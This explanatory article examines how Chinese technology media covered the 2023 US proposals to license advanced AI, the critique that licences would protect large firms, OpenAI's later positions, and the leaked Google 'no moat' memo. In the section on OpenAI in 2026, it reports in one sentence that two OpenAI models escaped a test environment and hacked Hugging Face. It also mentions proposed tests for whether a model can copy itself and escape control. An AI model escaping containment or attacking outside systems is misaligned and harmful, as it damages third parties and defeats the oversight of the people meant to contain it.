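# How Chinese technology media read the 2023 American AI licensing proposals as protection for large companies

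## The 2023 licensing proposals and the Chinese outlets that covered them

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models should need a government licence. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT six months earlier and would have been among the first companies to need one. Critics answered that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Chinese readers who followed the dispute in their own language depended on editors and translators, who chose which parts of it to carry over. The main American events of that year were these:

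- **4 May 2023:** A leaked memo appears online in which a Google engineer argues that neither Google nor OpenAI has a lasting advantage over open-source developers.
- **16 May 2023:** Altman testifies before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, with scientists and laboratory heads among the signatories.
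- **8 September 2023:** Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announce a framework for an AI law that includes licensing.
- **Late October and November 2023:** Leading AI scientists quarrel in public over whether such warnings serve the large companies.

### What Altman asked for

Altman presented the idea to the Senate in two versions. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, along with tests before release. Registration is milder than licensing because a developer only has to inform the state, not wait for its permission. Altman did not ask for a new agency in the written statement.

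The agency came up during questioning, which Hendrix (2023) reproduces in *Transcript*, published by Tech Policy Press. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody in the United States may build without a licence, and proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licences. Altman agreed. When Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three concrete rules, Altman began with that agency, which would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He then proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's control. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

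Altman left open where the threshold should lie. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, with a limit that regulators could raise or lower as algorithms improve, but he gave no figure. He preferred a list of capabilities, which is harder to write but more accurate, and gave as examples the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and that the models of 2023 did not need one.

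Altman also said that startups, independent researchers and open-source projects should work under a lighter framework, though not free of all rules, and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned that an agency could impose a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. A Chinese summary that reports the licence and leaves out the lighter framework describes a harsher plan than the one Altman put forward. That framework was only a stated intention, though, and its value would have depended on where Congress set the threshold. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models, which he said had dangers but also benefits, because the government would have fewer companies to watch.

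### Where the senators stood

The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators at the hearing in favour of a federal AI agency: Graham, Booker, Richard Durbin and Peter Welch. Welch had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology, and had already introduced a bill in the House to create a digital commission. Booker pointed to cars, which several federal agencies regulate. Durbin hoped for an American agency but doubted that it could do much about AI from abroad.

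Other senators were more hesitant. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough to cover the technology. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that even if Congress created ten agencies, the companies would outmaneuver any that lacked money and scientists. He added that rules can help big companies grow bigger. Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that the interests an agency regulates usually end up controlling it, and he preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

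The two witnesses who testified with Altman disagreed about whether a new agency was needed. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, wanted an agency and safety reviews like those for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. Pressed on whether developers should need a licence, she said that some potentially should. *An unlikely alliance*, The Decoder's short news report on the hearing, said that all three witnesses advocated licences. This English summary left out the disagreement before any translation took place, and a Chinese article based on it would repeat the error.

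### What Blumenthal and Hawley added

Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that in early June, within weeks of the hearing, Hawley was circulating an outline of five principles for AI legislation that included a licensing system for generative AI models. In September he and Blumenthal proposed a joint plan. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To obtain a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control their data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to limit regulatory capture.

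The framework went further than Altman had. It gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as an example of what it would cover, whereas Altman had told Hirono that existing models did not need the scheme. It contains no exemption for startups or open-source projects, although the word "sophisticated" excludes many of them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24* said the licensing requirements would probably slow the open-source release of highly capable models.

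The licence was only one of the document's five parts. The second included Hawley's proposal to let private citizens sue AI companies. Another would use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversary nations. The remaining parts dealt with transparency and the protection of consumers and children. A Chinese editor could therefore focus on either who may build AI in America or what America would keep from China.

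Not all large companies resisted. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, called the framework "a strong and positive step". The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* quoted his remark with approval.

### Proposal, bill and law

None of this was law, and in 2023 the licensing plan was not yet a bill either. A witness's suggestions at a hearing go into the record but bind nobody. A member of Congress must formally introduce a bill, which becomes law once both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or once Congress overrides a veto. On the day of Altman's testimony, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules.

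The September framework stood between the first stage and the second. Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023) reported that two senators had endorsed an outline and that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. A year later, AGORA's policy database entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) still listed it as proposed and not enacted. The title can confuse Chinese readers because Chinese writers commonly use 法案 both for a bill and for an act already in force, as in their usual name for the European Union's AI Act. Readers therefore cannot tell from that word in a headline whether a measure has become law.

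The idea of requiring permission before release survived in other forms. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal testing before deployment (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). By then Altman had changed course. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, he and other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. In *Transcript*, Lima-Strong (2025) called this a notable shift in posture.

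In June 2026 a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives proposed licensing auditors instead of developers. Large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to audit them twice a year, and those that broke the audit rules would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block the release of models that the government judged unsafe, but they had published no text, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill most similar to the 2023 plan comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for advanced AI work. It was still pending in November 2026,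 according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

China was drafting its own rules for generative AI in the same months of 2023, and the final version was less strict than the first draft.

### Moats, capture and open weights

In business writing, a **moat** is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's business. The Chinese word is 护城河, literally a river that protects a city. A moat can be a well-known brand, a patent, or a factory that nobody else can afford. A **regulatory moat** comes from rules that rivals find harder to meet than the leading firm does. Chinese writers also use 壁垒 (**barrier**) for an obstacle to entering a market, often where an English writer would say "moat".

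**Regulatory capture** (监管俘获) occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit. It overlaps with the idea of a regulatory moat, but a moat can exist without capture, as when a rule shelters large companies by accident because its drafters did not think about small ones. Showing capture requires evidence of who shaped the rule and how.

An **open-weight model** is one whose parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, are available for anyone to download and run. In 2023 most people called such models open source, and Meta's Llama was the best-known example. OpenAI instead kept the parameters of its most powerful models within OpenAI and Microsoft, and customers sent their requests to its servers.

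That difference mattered in China before anyone in Washington spoke of licences. Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the technology site 钛媒体 that Chinese users would struggle as long as OpenAI's main model stayed closed and they could reach it only through the company's interface. He called this a bottleneck. ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*, an English-language newsletter issue apparently from December 2022, includes a translation of the interview. An American rule that slowed open-weight releases would have mattered to a Chinese reader with that worry.

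### The kinds of Chinese outlet

Specialist AI media write for engineers, students and investors. The best known are 机器之心 (Synced in English), 量子位 (QbitAI) and 新智元 (AI Era). They publish quickly and often, and much of their coverage is about foreign papers, products and disputes. Many readers find them through their accounts on WeChat, the messaging and publishing platform.

Business technology sites such as 36氪 (36Kr), 虎嗅 (Huxiu) and 钛媒体 (TMTPost) cover companies, markets and investment. They mix their own reporting with outside columns and republished articles, so the site that carries an article may not be the outlet that produced it. The 钛媒体 article in ChinaTalk's selection used an American product to discuss how China could build its own ChatGPT and give up what the article called Silicon Valley worship. Because it is a single article that predates the licensing debate, it does not show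 how the site covered Altman's testimony.

General news outlets reach a wider public. 澎湃 (The Paper) is a state-owned news site in Shanghai, and 环球时报 (Global Times) belongs to the same group as *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Not every article in a state-owned outlet states government policy. Outside organisations can also publish on 澎湃 through their own accounts, and those articles reflect the views of the organisations that posted them.

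CSDN is a platform for software developers that publishes news alongside blog posts, which any user can write. Self-media (自媒体) are accounts that individuals or small teams run on WeChat and similar platforms. Some are run by experts, and others by people who mainly rewrite whatever is popular that day.

Hsiao's *OpenAI proposed license to regulate AI, Baidu urges self content moderation* covered Altman's proposal alongside a call from the Chinese search company Baidu for companies to moderate their own content. The article appeared in English in DIGITIMES Asia, a trade publication in Taipei, so it is not evidence of what mainland media told their readers.

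### One article in many places

Suppose a writer at a specialist outlet reads an English report on the hearing and posts a Chinese version on WeChat. A business site republishes it with permission. The specialist outlet also posts it through its account on a general news site, a CSDN user copies it into a blog, and a self-media account shortens it under a sharper headline. A search returns five pages on five sites, perhaps with five dates, but only one person has read the English report and decided what it meant.

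Those five pages show that the article was republished, but not that five newsrooms reached the same judgement. If the first writer misread a sentence, the other four pages repeat the mistake. Credit lines often show where an article came from: 转载 marks a repost, 来源 names a source, and 经授权发布 means that the site publishes with permission. Where a site has removed the credit line, identical wording or the same odd rendering of a name often shows that the pages share a source.

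Like articles, people can appear more than once. ChinaTalk's selection quotes Huang Minlie from 钛媒体 and then a Huang Mingjie from another business outlet, EqualOcean. The Chinese characters and the company beside the second name show that they are the same man, so it would be a mistake to count them as two experts who agree.

Several articles can also rely on the same foreign reports. Hsiao's account of the hearing draws on the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Bloomberg. A Chinese article based on those reports would add another publisher to the list without adding independent evidence of what Altman said.

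### Translating and amplifying

Translating an argument means putting it into Chinese with about the prominence it had in the original. Amplifying it means giving it more prominence, through a headline, repetition or the writer's own endorsement. Late in the hearing, for example, Marcus told Welch that burdensome rules might keep out small companies, and he called this danger regulatory capture. A full Chinese transcript that keeps the remark in its place translates it. An article amplifies the remark if it puts it in the headline or adds that Marcus has exposed the real purpose of the plan. Reposting also amplifies an argument by bringing it to more readers, though the copies add no independent support.

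A Chinese article has to be compared with the text its writer actually used. BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023), published the day after the hearing, mentioned the disagreement in its headline. A translator who kept that headline would give the critics more prominence than they had in the Senate, but no more than they had in the English article. Much foreign news in Chinese also appears as 编译, a mixture of translation and editing in which a writer may combine several English sources and shorten each one. The emphasis in such an article can come from any of the sources or from the Chinese editor, and only comparing them side by side will show which.

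## Why critics said licences would protect large AI companies

The critics made their case within weeks of Altman's testimony, in blog posts, an investor's essay and a podcast. None of them set out every step in order. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Meeting the conditions of a licence costs a small company about as much as a large one.
2. The leading companies help to write those conditions.
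3. A developer that releases its model's weights cannot meet conditions that require control over later use.
4. Licences therefore reduce competition.
5. The leading companies ask for licences because licences reduce competition.

The first three statements are reasons to believe the fourth. The fifth is about motive and does not follow from the others. A company can gain from a rule that it supports for some other reason, just as a maker of solid cars gains from crash tests that its engineers think are necessary. Even if the first four statements are right about what a licence would do to the market, separate evidence is needed to show why Altman asked for one.

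### Costs, standards and open weights

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the size of the business. Lawyers have to read the same statute, and engineers have to document the same tests, whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A company with more customers therefore pays less per customer.

The economist Joshua Gans, writing the day after the hearing, warned that the risk and delay of licensing would limit investors' potential returns from startups, so fewer startups would enter the market. He expected those that succeeded anyway to sell themselves to a company that already had a licence, at a price that suited the buyer, because applying for their own would be burdensome. He saw the same pattern in biotechnology, where large pharmaceutical companies stand ready to buy startups that face the drug regulator. He added that antitrust law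 would not help, because the government itself would have created the restriction.

Gans also expected the incumbents to influence the criteria. *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official record of the U.S. Senate's May hearing, contains some early signs of how they could. Altman promised Senator Kennedy a longer list of dangerous capabilities to test for, and offered to recommend people who could run the new agency. He offered to send Senator Ossoff's office a considered answer on where the threshold should lie. He told Senator Hawley that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had developed for releasing GPT-4. The senators had asked for most of this, and few people outside the laboratories knew how to test such models. None of this proves that OpenAI would have written the rules, but an agency that started from this material would have been building on OpenAI's own practice.

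Marcus told Kennedy that he wanted an agency with authority to "call things back" after release. OpenAI could obey such an order because it kept the weights of its best models private, but a developer that has published its weights cannot retrieve the copies or see what their owners do with them. *The AI Challenge* (2023), an essay by Pablo Chavez that Jordan Schneider published in ChinaTalk, described a letter in which Blumenthal and Hawley complained to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that anyone in the world could obtain Llama "without monitoring or oversight". Chavez, who had held policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, thought that Hawley's licensing principle, which appeared to apply to generative models of any size, seemed incompatible with open-source development without more detail. He also wrote that, realistically, only an organised and well-funded open-source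 project could comply with a European draft that would have held developers responsible for a model's performance and security throughout its life.

How much a licence would protect large companies depends on its conditions. A developer of open-weight models can test a model, hire an auditor and publish the results before release as well as any other developer can. The only requirements it can't meet are those that apply after release, such as monitoring users or withdrawing the model.

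Licences would therefore plausibly reduce competition, though by how much would depend on details that nobody had settled in 2023. Even a large reduction would not show that licensing was a mistake. Countries accept having fewer makers of medicines and nuclear reactors so that these products are safer, and the critics' argument leaves out the safety that a licence might provide. Gans still wanted the government to play a role. He asked for safe harbours, meaning conditions under which a company is protected from penalties, and for cheaper licensing and disclosure. Ideally, he wrote, companies would register and then pay for any harm they caused.

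### A licence that costs $2 million a year

No proposal put a price on a licence, but suppose one cost $2 million a year in fees, staff and testing. A company with annual revenue of $1 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while one with revenue of $5 million would spend 40%, which few young businesses could survive.

Altman's plan changes the result because it exempts models below a capability threshold. In a later tweet, which Chavez quotes, Altman wrote that "we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold". The table compares his plan with a rule that covers every developer.

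| Illustrative developer | Yearly revenue | Cost if every model needs a licence | Cost if only models above the threshold need one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company, model above the threshold | $1 billion | 0.2% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
| Startup, model below the threshold | $5 million | 40% of revenue | None |
| Startup, model above the threshold | $5 million | 40% of revenue | 40% of revenue |

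The exemption would spare startups with small models from the licence, though not from any lighter rules Altman had in mind for them. Most AI startups in 2023 would have been exempt, since they built products on other companies' models or trained modest ones of their own. The licence would still burden newcomers trying to catch up with OpenAI or Google, the kind of rivals those companies had most reason to fear.

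However, revenue is a poor measure of what that newcomer can afford. Training a leading model is expensive, and investors pay for it long before there are customers. If training cost $50 million, another illustrative figure, the licence would add 4% to that. Investors willing to pay for the training would probably pay for the licence too. They might instead be put off by the chance that the agency would refuse the licence or take a year to decide.

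Licensing would also still affect open-weight developers above the threshold, whatever their size. Chavez understood Altman to be suggesting that open source should not be permitted above it at all. Altman had been less definite with Ossoff, and did not say what should happen to open releases of the more capable models. If the licence conditions ruled out such releases, the developer most affected might be Meta, a large company. Small companies would need no licence themselves, but they could no longer download the strongest models for free.

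All of this assumes the threshold stays high. If regulators lowered it, as Altman thought better algorithms might require, smaller developers could also need a licence.

### How the critics differed

Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, published the week after the hearing, made the most direct accusation, linking Altman's testimony to the no-moat memo. It argued that if open-source developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI, as the memo's author believed, Congress could supply the protection that the market had not. It also disputed Senator Durbin's remark that he could not recall companies pleading for regulation, since Zuckerberg had told some of the same senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight. It quoted Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, as warning that a licence to train models would "further concentrate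 power in the hands of a few".

Techdirt had little evidence of Altman's motive. The memo records what one engineer at a rival company thought, and Techdirt offered nothing to show that Altman agreed with him. The article also doubted whether Altman fully recognised the policy implications of his own proposal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he designed it as a moat. It therefore concluded only that the executives "more likely" wanted protection than the good of humanity.

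The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June on the website of a16z, the investment firm he co-founded. The essay borrowed a distinction that economists draw from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while "Bootleggers" got rich selling it illegally. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are people who truly fear catastrophe, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from startups and open source.

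This version of the argument allows that some supporters of regulation are sincere. Andreessen held that the Bootleggers, who stand to profit from regulation, usually win, and that they use the Baptists, who sincerely believe in it, as cover even when the Baptists are right. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. He wrote that the same banks are now much larger. Their growth after the law does not show that the law caused it, which would require evidence of how much they would have grown without it.

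A month later Andreessen repeated the charge on a podcast that his firm sponsors. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) reports that he said big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" in which a firm would need "fleets of lawyers" and endless compliance checklists. He thought the lobbying was worse than usual because it targeted open source as well as startups. When Confino asked which companies he meant, a spokesperson for his firm declined to give examples, so nobody could check the claim against any one company's record.

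Andreessen had interests of his own. His firm invests in startups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which had the most to lose from limits on open weights. That does not make him wrong, but readers who discount Altman's testimony because OpenAI stood to gain should discount Andreessen's argument for the same reason. He did not oppose large companies as such. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted big AI companies to build as aggressively as startups but not be "allowed to achieve regulatory capture".

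He also stretched the word Bootlegger to cover researchers whose universities or think tanks pay them to "foster AI panic". Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of the links given as proof and found researchers already employed at Stanford who had studied AI's benefits as well as its dangers. If a salary is enough to make someone a Bootlegger, almost every expert on the subject is one, and the label no longer helps a reader decide whose warnings to distrust. The essay ends by describing Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk of all, so a Chinese editor who wanted to use the passage on cartels would have had to decide what to do with the ending.

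The blogger Matt Rickard, in *On Regulating AI*, was the most cautious of the three. Writing when ChatGPT was six months old, he asked why Altman would want regulation and listed four hypotheses:

- **Social responsibility:** Altman is genuinely worried, and OpenAI knows better than lawmakers where the technology may go.
- **Regulatory capture:** OpenAI is ahead and wants barriers that keep others behind, a method Rickard thought almost every large technology company had tried.
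- **Public image:** OpenAI wants to look trustworthy beside competitors such as Anthropic, which had made safety part of its brand.
- **Policy influence:** Rules are coming anyway, and a company that joins in early can shape them.

Rickard did not choose among the four explanations, and more than one could be true. Altman's testimony is consistent with all of them. A Chinese article that reported only the second would read as an accusation, although Rickard had only asked a question.

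### What defenders could answer

The exemption for smaller models is one answer to the charge that licences would protect large companies, and it bears on motive as well as on cost. It is evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that these companies wanted only to crush small rivals, since they would then have had no reason to exempt those rivals. But it is not evidence against the more careful version, that they feared well-funded rivals or free models as good as their own, since they could then offer the exemption while giving up little.

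Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. This is weak evidence that he was not acting out of self-interest, because a chief executive without shares may still want his company to win.

People who stood to gain little from protecting OpenAI also wanted strict controls. Marcus wanted licences even though he had himself raised the danger of regulatory capture. He had founded AI companies, but in his opening statement he attacked OpenAI for drifting from its mission and becoming "largely beholden to Microsoft". In March he had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. So had Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who stayed at his university when many of his peers joined large technology companies. OpenAI would have been the first company affected by such a pause, and Altman told Hawley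 that the letter took the wrong approach.

Support from such people shows that a person can want controls on AI for reasons other than profit, but it cannot show what Altman wanted, and Andreessen's theory already allows for sincere allies. Marcus, who sat beside Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". This is one critic's impression of Altman's manner, and it deserves only a little weight.

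The behaviour of other large companies is better evidence, at least against the broader charge, which Meta's Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng pressed later in 2023, that talk of extinction served corporate lobbying. If such talk were a dependable way to win protection, most of the biggest technology companies ignored it:

- **Microsoft:** Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence.
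- **Meta:** Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and in 2024 he still thought such risks far from anything his company would build in the next year.
- **Amazon:** Jeff Bezos, its founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
- **Nvidia:** Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the *New Yorker* in November 2023 that the technology had never worried him.

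The exceptions included Elon Musk, who had warned about extinction for years, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the extinction statement. More importantly, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it, and their laboratories were the most likely to hold licences for the most advanced models. The pattern is evidence against a plot by the whole technology industry, but weaker evidence about these three laboratories. A company can also seek favourable rules without mentioning extinction, and Meta, which gave its models away, had a commercial reason to play down the danger.

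### What OpenAI did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI stopped wanting licences while it still had rivals, which suggests that keeping rivals out was not its reason for wanting them. In 2024 it joined Google and Meta in opposing California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most advanced models disclose their safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophe.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the transcript Lima-Strong published. The transcript's introduction describes this as criticism of proposals that would make developers vet their systems before release. But Cruz had asked specifically about requiring government approval, which is close to what Altman had recommended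 two years earlier.

When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman answered that "some policy is good", but added that learning more about how the world works had made him more afraid of policy going too far. He worried that governments would set standards too early, and preferred to let the industry work them out first and then have a government body make them official. That arrangement would give the leading companies a large part in writing the standards, as critics of the 2023 plan had feared, even though it would not involve a licence.

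Altman's reversal is hard to explain if he had wanted licences to protect OpenAI from competition, because he gave up the most obvious protection while competition was growing. Concern about dangerous models doesn't easily explain it either, since he dropped the idea as the models became more powerful. Either explanation of his original request could still be right. An American licence would not have bound Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, so by 2025 it might have slowed OpenAI more than it protected it. OpenAI was also about to release an open model of its own, as Altman told the same hearing. Or he may have changed his mind about regulation, as his answer to Schatz suggests.

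The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered a simpler explanation in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. His main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington, which had shifted from restraining AI to racing China. This is close to Rickard's hypothesis about policy influence and would account for both hearings, but it is a guess, and Altman gave Schatz a different reason.

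In August 2026 OpenAI again asked for more regulation, through changes to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which it had lobbied against in 2025. The act requires AI companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, whose chief executive had objected to licences in 2023.

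Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a regulatory "moat", because established companies can absorb the expense more easily than new ones. OpenAI had made the same point in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom.

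SB 53's revenue threshold limits how far that premise applies. The illustrative startup with $5 million in revenue would owe nothing under the law, and a company just large enough to be covered would spend 0.4% of its revenue on a $2 million requirement. Kimura's warning about small companies would come true only if California lowered the threshold or other governments copied the rules without it. Some costs are also not fixed. OpenAI said its new safeguards needed a meaningful amount of computing power, and that expense would probably rise with the amount of training a company does.

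The timing fits several motives. A company whose models have just broken into another business has good reason to think monitoring during training is necessary, and it has a reputation to repair. It also gains if competitors must pay for safeguards that it has already paid for and that, by its own account, caused "great cost and delays". Kimura thought the advantage to OpenAI and the need for protection could both be real. The request shows that OpenAI was again willing to support rules that would burden some competitors. It is weaker evidence about 2023, because OpenAI was not asking California to decide who may build a model.

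## The leaked Google memo in Chinese

Techdirt relied on the leaked Google memo when it accused Altman of wanting the government to build him a moat, but the memo mentions neither Altman nor Congress. A Google engineer wrote it for his colleagues to persuade the company to work with open-source developers, and much of it is about a cheap way to train models. A Chinese reader who saw the memo without Techdirt's commentary would have had little reason to connect it with licences.

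### How the memo became public

Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *'We have no secret sauce'*, identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. They reported that he posted it on an internal Google system in early April 2023 and that colleagues shared it thousands of times over the following weeks. The memo ends with a timeline whose last entry is 15 April, so Sernau either kept adding to it or posted it a little later than they reported.

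An anonymous person shared the memo on a public server on Discord, a chat platform, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May. In a disclaimer above the text, Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, said they had checked that the document was real. Their only changes were to reformat it and remove links to internal pages. They warned that it gave one employee's opinion, not the whole company's, and added, "We do not agree with what is written below." Other researchers they had asked did not agree with it either.

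Their headline undercut the disclaimer by putting Google's name directly in front of the quotation. Among other English-language outlets, The Decoder opened its report by noting that the document probably represented a single opinion within Google, and The Next Platform reminded readers that the company's thousands of researchers all have their own opinions. *Fortune* ran the story by Love and colleagues under a headline saying a "top Google engineer admits" that the company is falling behind, which makes an opinion sound like a confession. If a Chinese article presents the memo as Google's own view, the mistake may have come from its English source.

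### What Sernau argued

Sernau told his colleagues that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while a third competitor, open source, overtook them both. His memo's title used "moat" in the business sense. In *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, Daniel (2023) traced that sense to the investor Warren Buffett.

The story began on 24 February 2023, when Meta launched LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone leaked the weights, and anyone with a suitable computer could then experiment with a capable model.

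On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had LLaMA running on a MacBook without a graphics processor, by storing each parameter less precisely. LLaMA could continue a piece of text, but nobody had yet trained it to follow instructions. On 13 March a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version that could follow them. On 28 March another group showed that an hour of training could teach LLaMA to answer science questions that include pictures, and two days later researchers from several universities announced Vicuna, which cost $300 to train. Sernau's timeline misdates Gerganov's work to 18 March and Vicuna to 19 March. He attributed the fast pace to each group being able to build on the others' work. He wrote that the barrier to entry had fallen from the output of a major research organisation to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

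### Why LoRA made fine-tuning cheap

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Most of a language model's parameters are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two much smaller matrices.

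If the original matrix W has d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned matrix is W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only the r × (d + k) numbers in B and A, while the d × k numbers in W stay fixed. The method saves work because r, the maximum rank of the correction BA, is small.

The first row of the table below is an example from *制造一只电子喵 (qwen2.5:0.5b 微调 LoRA 使用 llama-factory)*, a tutorial by the Chinese blogger 穷人小水滴 on making an "electronic cat" out of a small model. Readers can check the example by hand. The other two rows apply the same formula to a matrix 4,096 numbers wide, the width of the smallest LLaMA model.

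| Size of matrix | Rank (r) | Numbers in the matrix | Numbers that LoRA trains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 2 | 10,000 | 400 | 25 times |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 65,536 | 256 times |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 | 16,777,216 | 8,192 | 2,048 times |

Sernau's figure, a reduction of up to several thousand times, therefore applies to very low ranks and large matrices. A low rank makes the correction less flexible. A correction of rank 2, for example, can change the matrix in only two independent directions, but that is often enough for a model that already has most of the ability it needs.

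Corrections can also be added together. Two of rank 2 can sum to one of rank 4, and fifty could in principle reach the full rank of a 100 × 100 matrix. Sernau concluded that many people could keep a model up to date through small additions, without paying to retrain it from the beginning. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, posted on the day of the leak, drew the commercial conclusion that being able to train large models from scratch on expensive hardware was a much smaller advantage than people had thought. However, the arithmetic shows only what the combined corrections could represent. One person's correction can interfere with another's, and Sernau gave no measurements of how well many of them would combine.

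### How strong the evidence was

The memo includes a chart from the Vicuna announcement, for which GPT-4 graded the answers of several models, with ChatGPT's score set at 100%. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92% and Google's own chatbot, Bard, 93%. Sernau himself called this evaluation method suspect.

Human judges gave a similar but less dramatic result. When people compared answers from Koala, a Berkeley model, with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, though ChatGPT kept a slight lead. Sernau headed this entry with the stronger claim that real humans could not tell the two apart. People may like two answers equally well and still see a clear difference between them.

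The cost comparison is also less favourable to open source than it looks. Sernau wrote that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The $100 paid only for fine-tuning, because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. Vicuna's makers also trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so part of its quality came from OpenAI's model. Developers who build on a leading company's models and train on their output can follow that company closely and cheaply, but they will find it harder to overtake. Sernau answered that the chip company Cerebras had trained open models from scratch, which freed the community from LLaMA. But those models copied the design of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020.

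Critics at the time accepted part of his case. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group whose software had gone into several open models, replied the next day that the big companies' technical moats were eroding and had perhaps never been as deep as people claimed. It added that the companies' advantages in business and resources would remain. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued that open-source AI was thriving but still could not displace the proprietary models.

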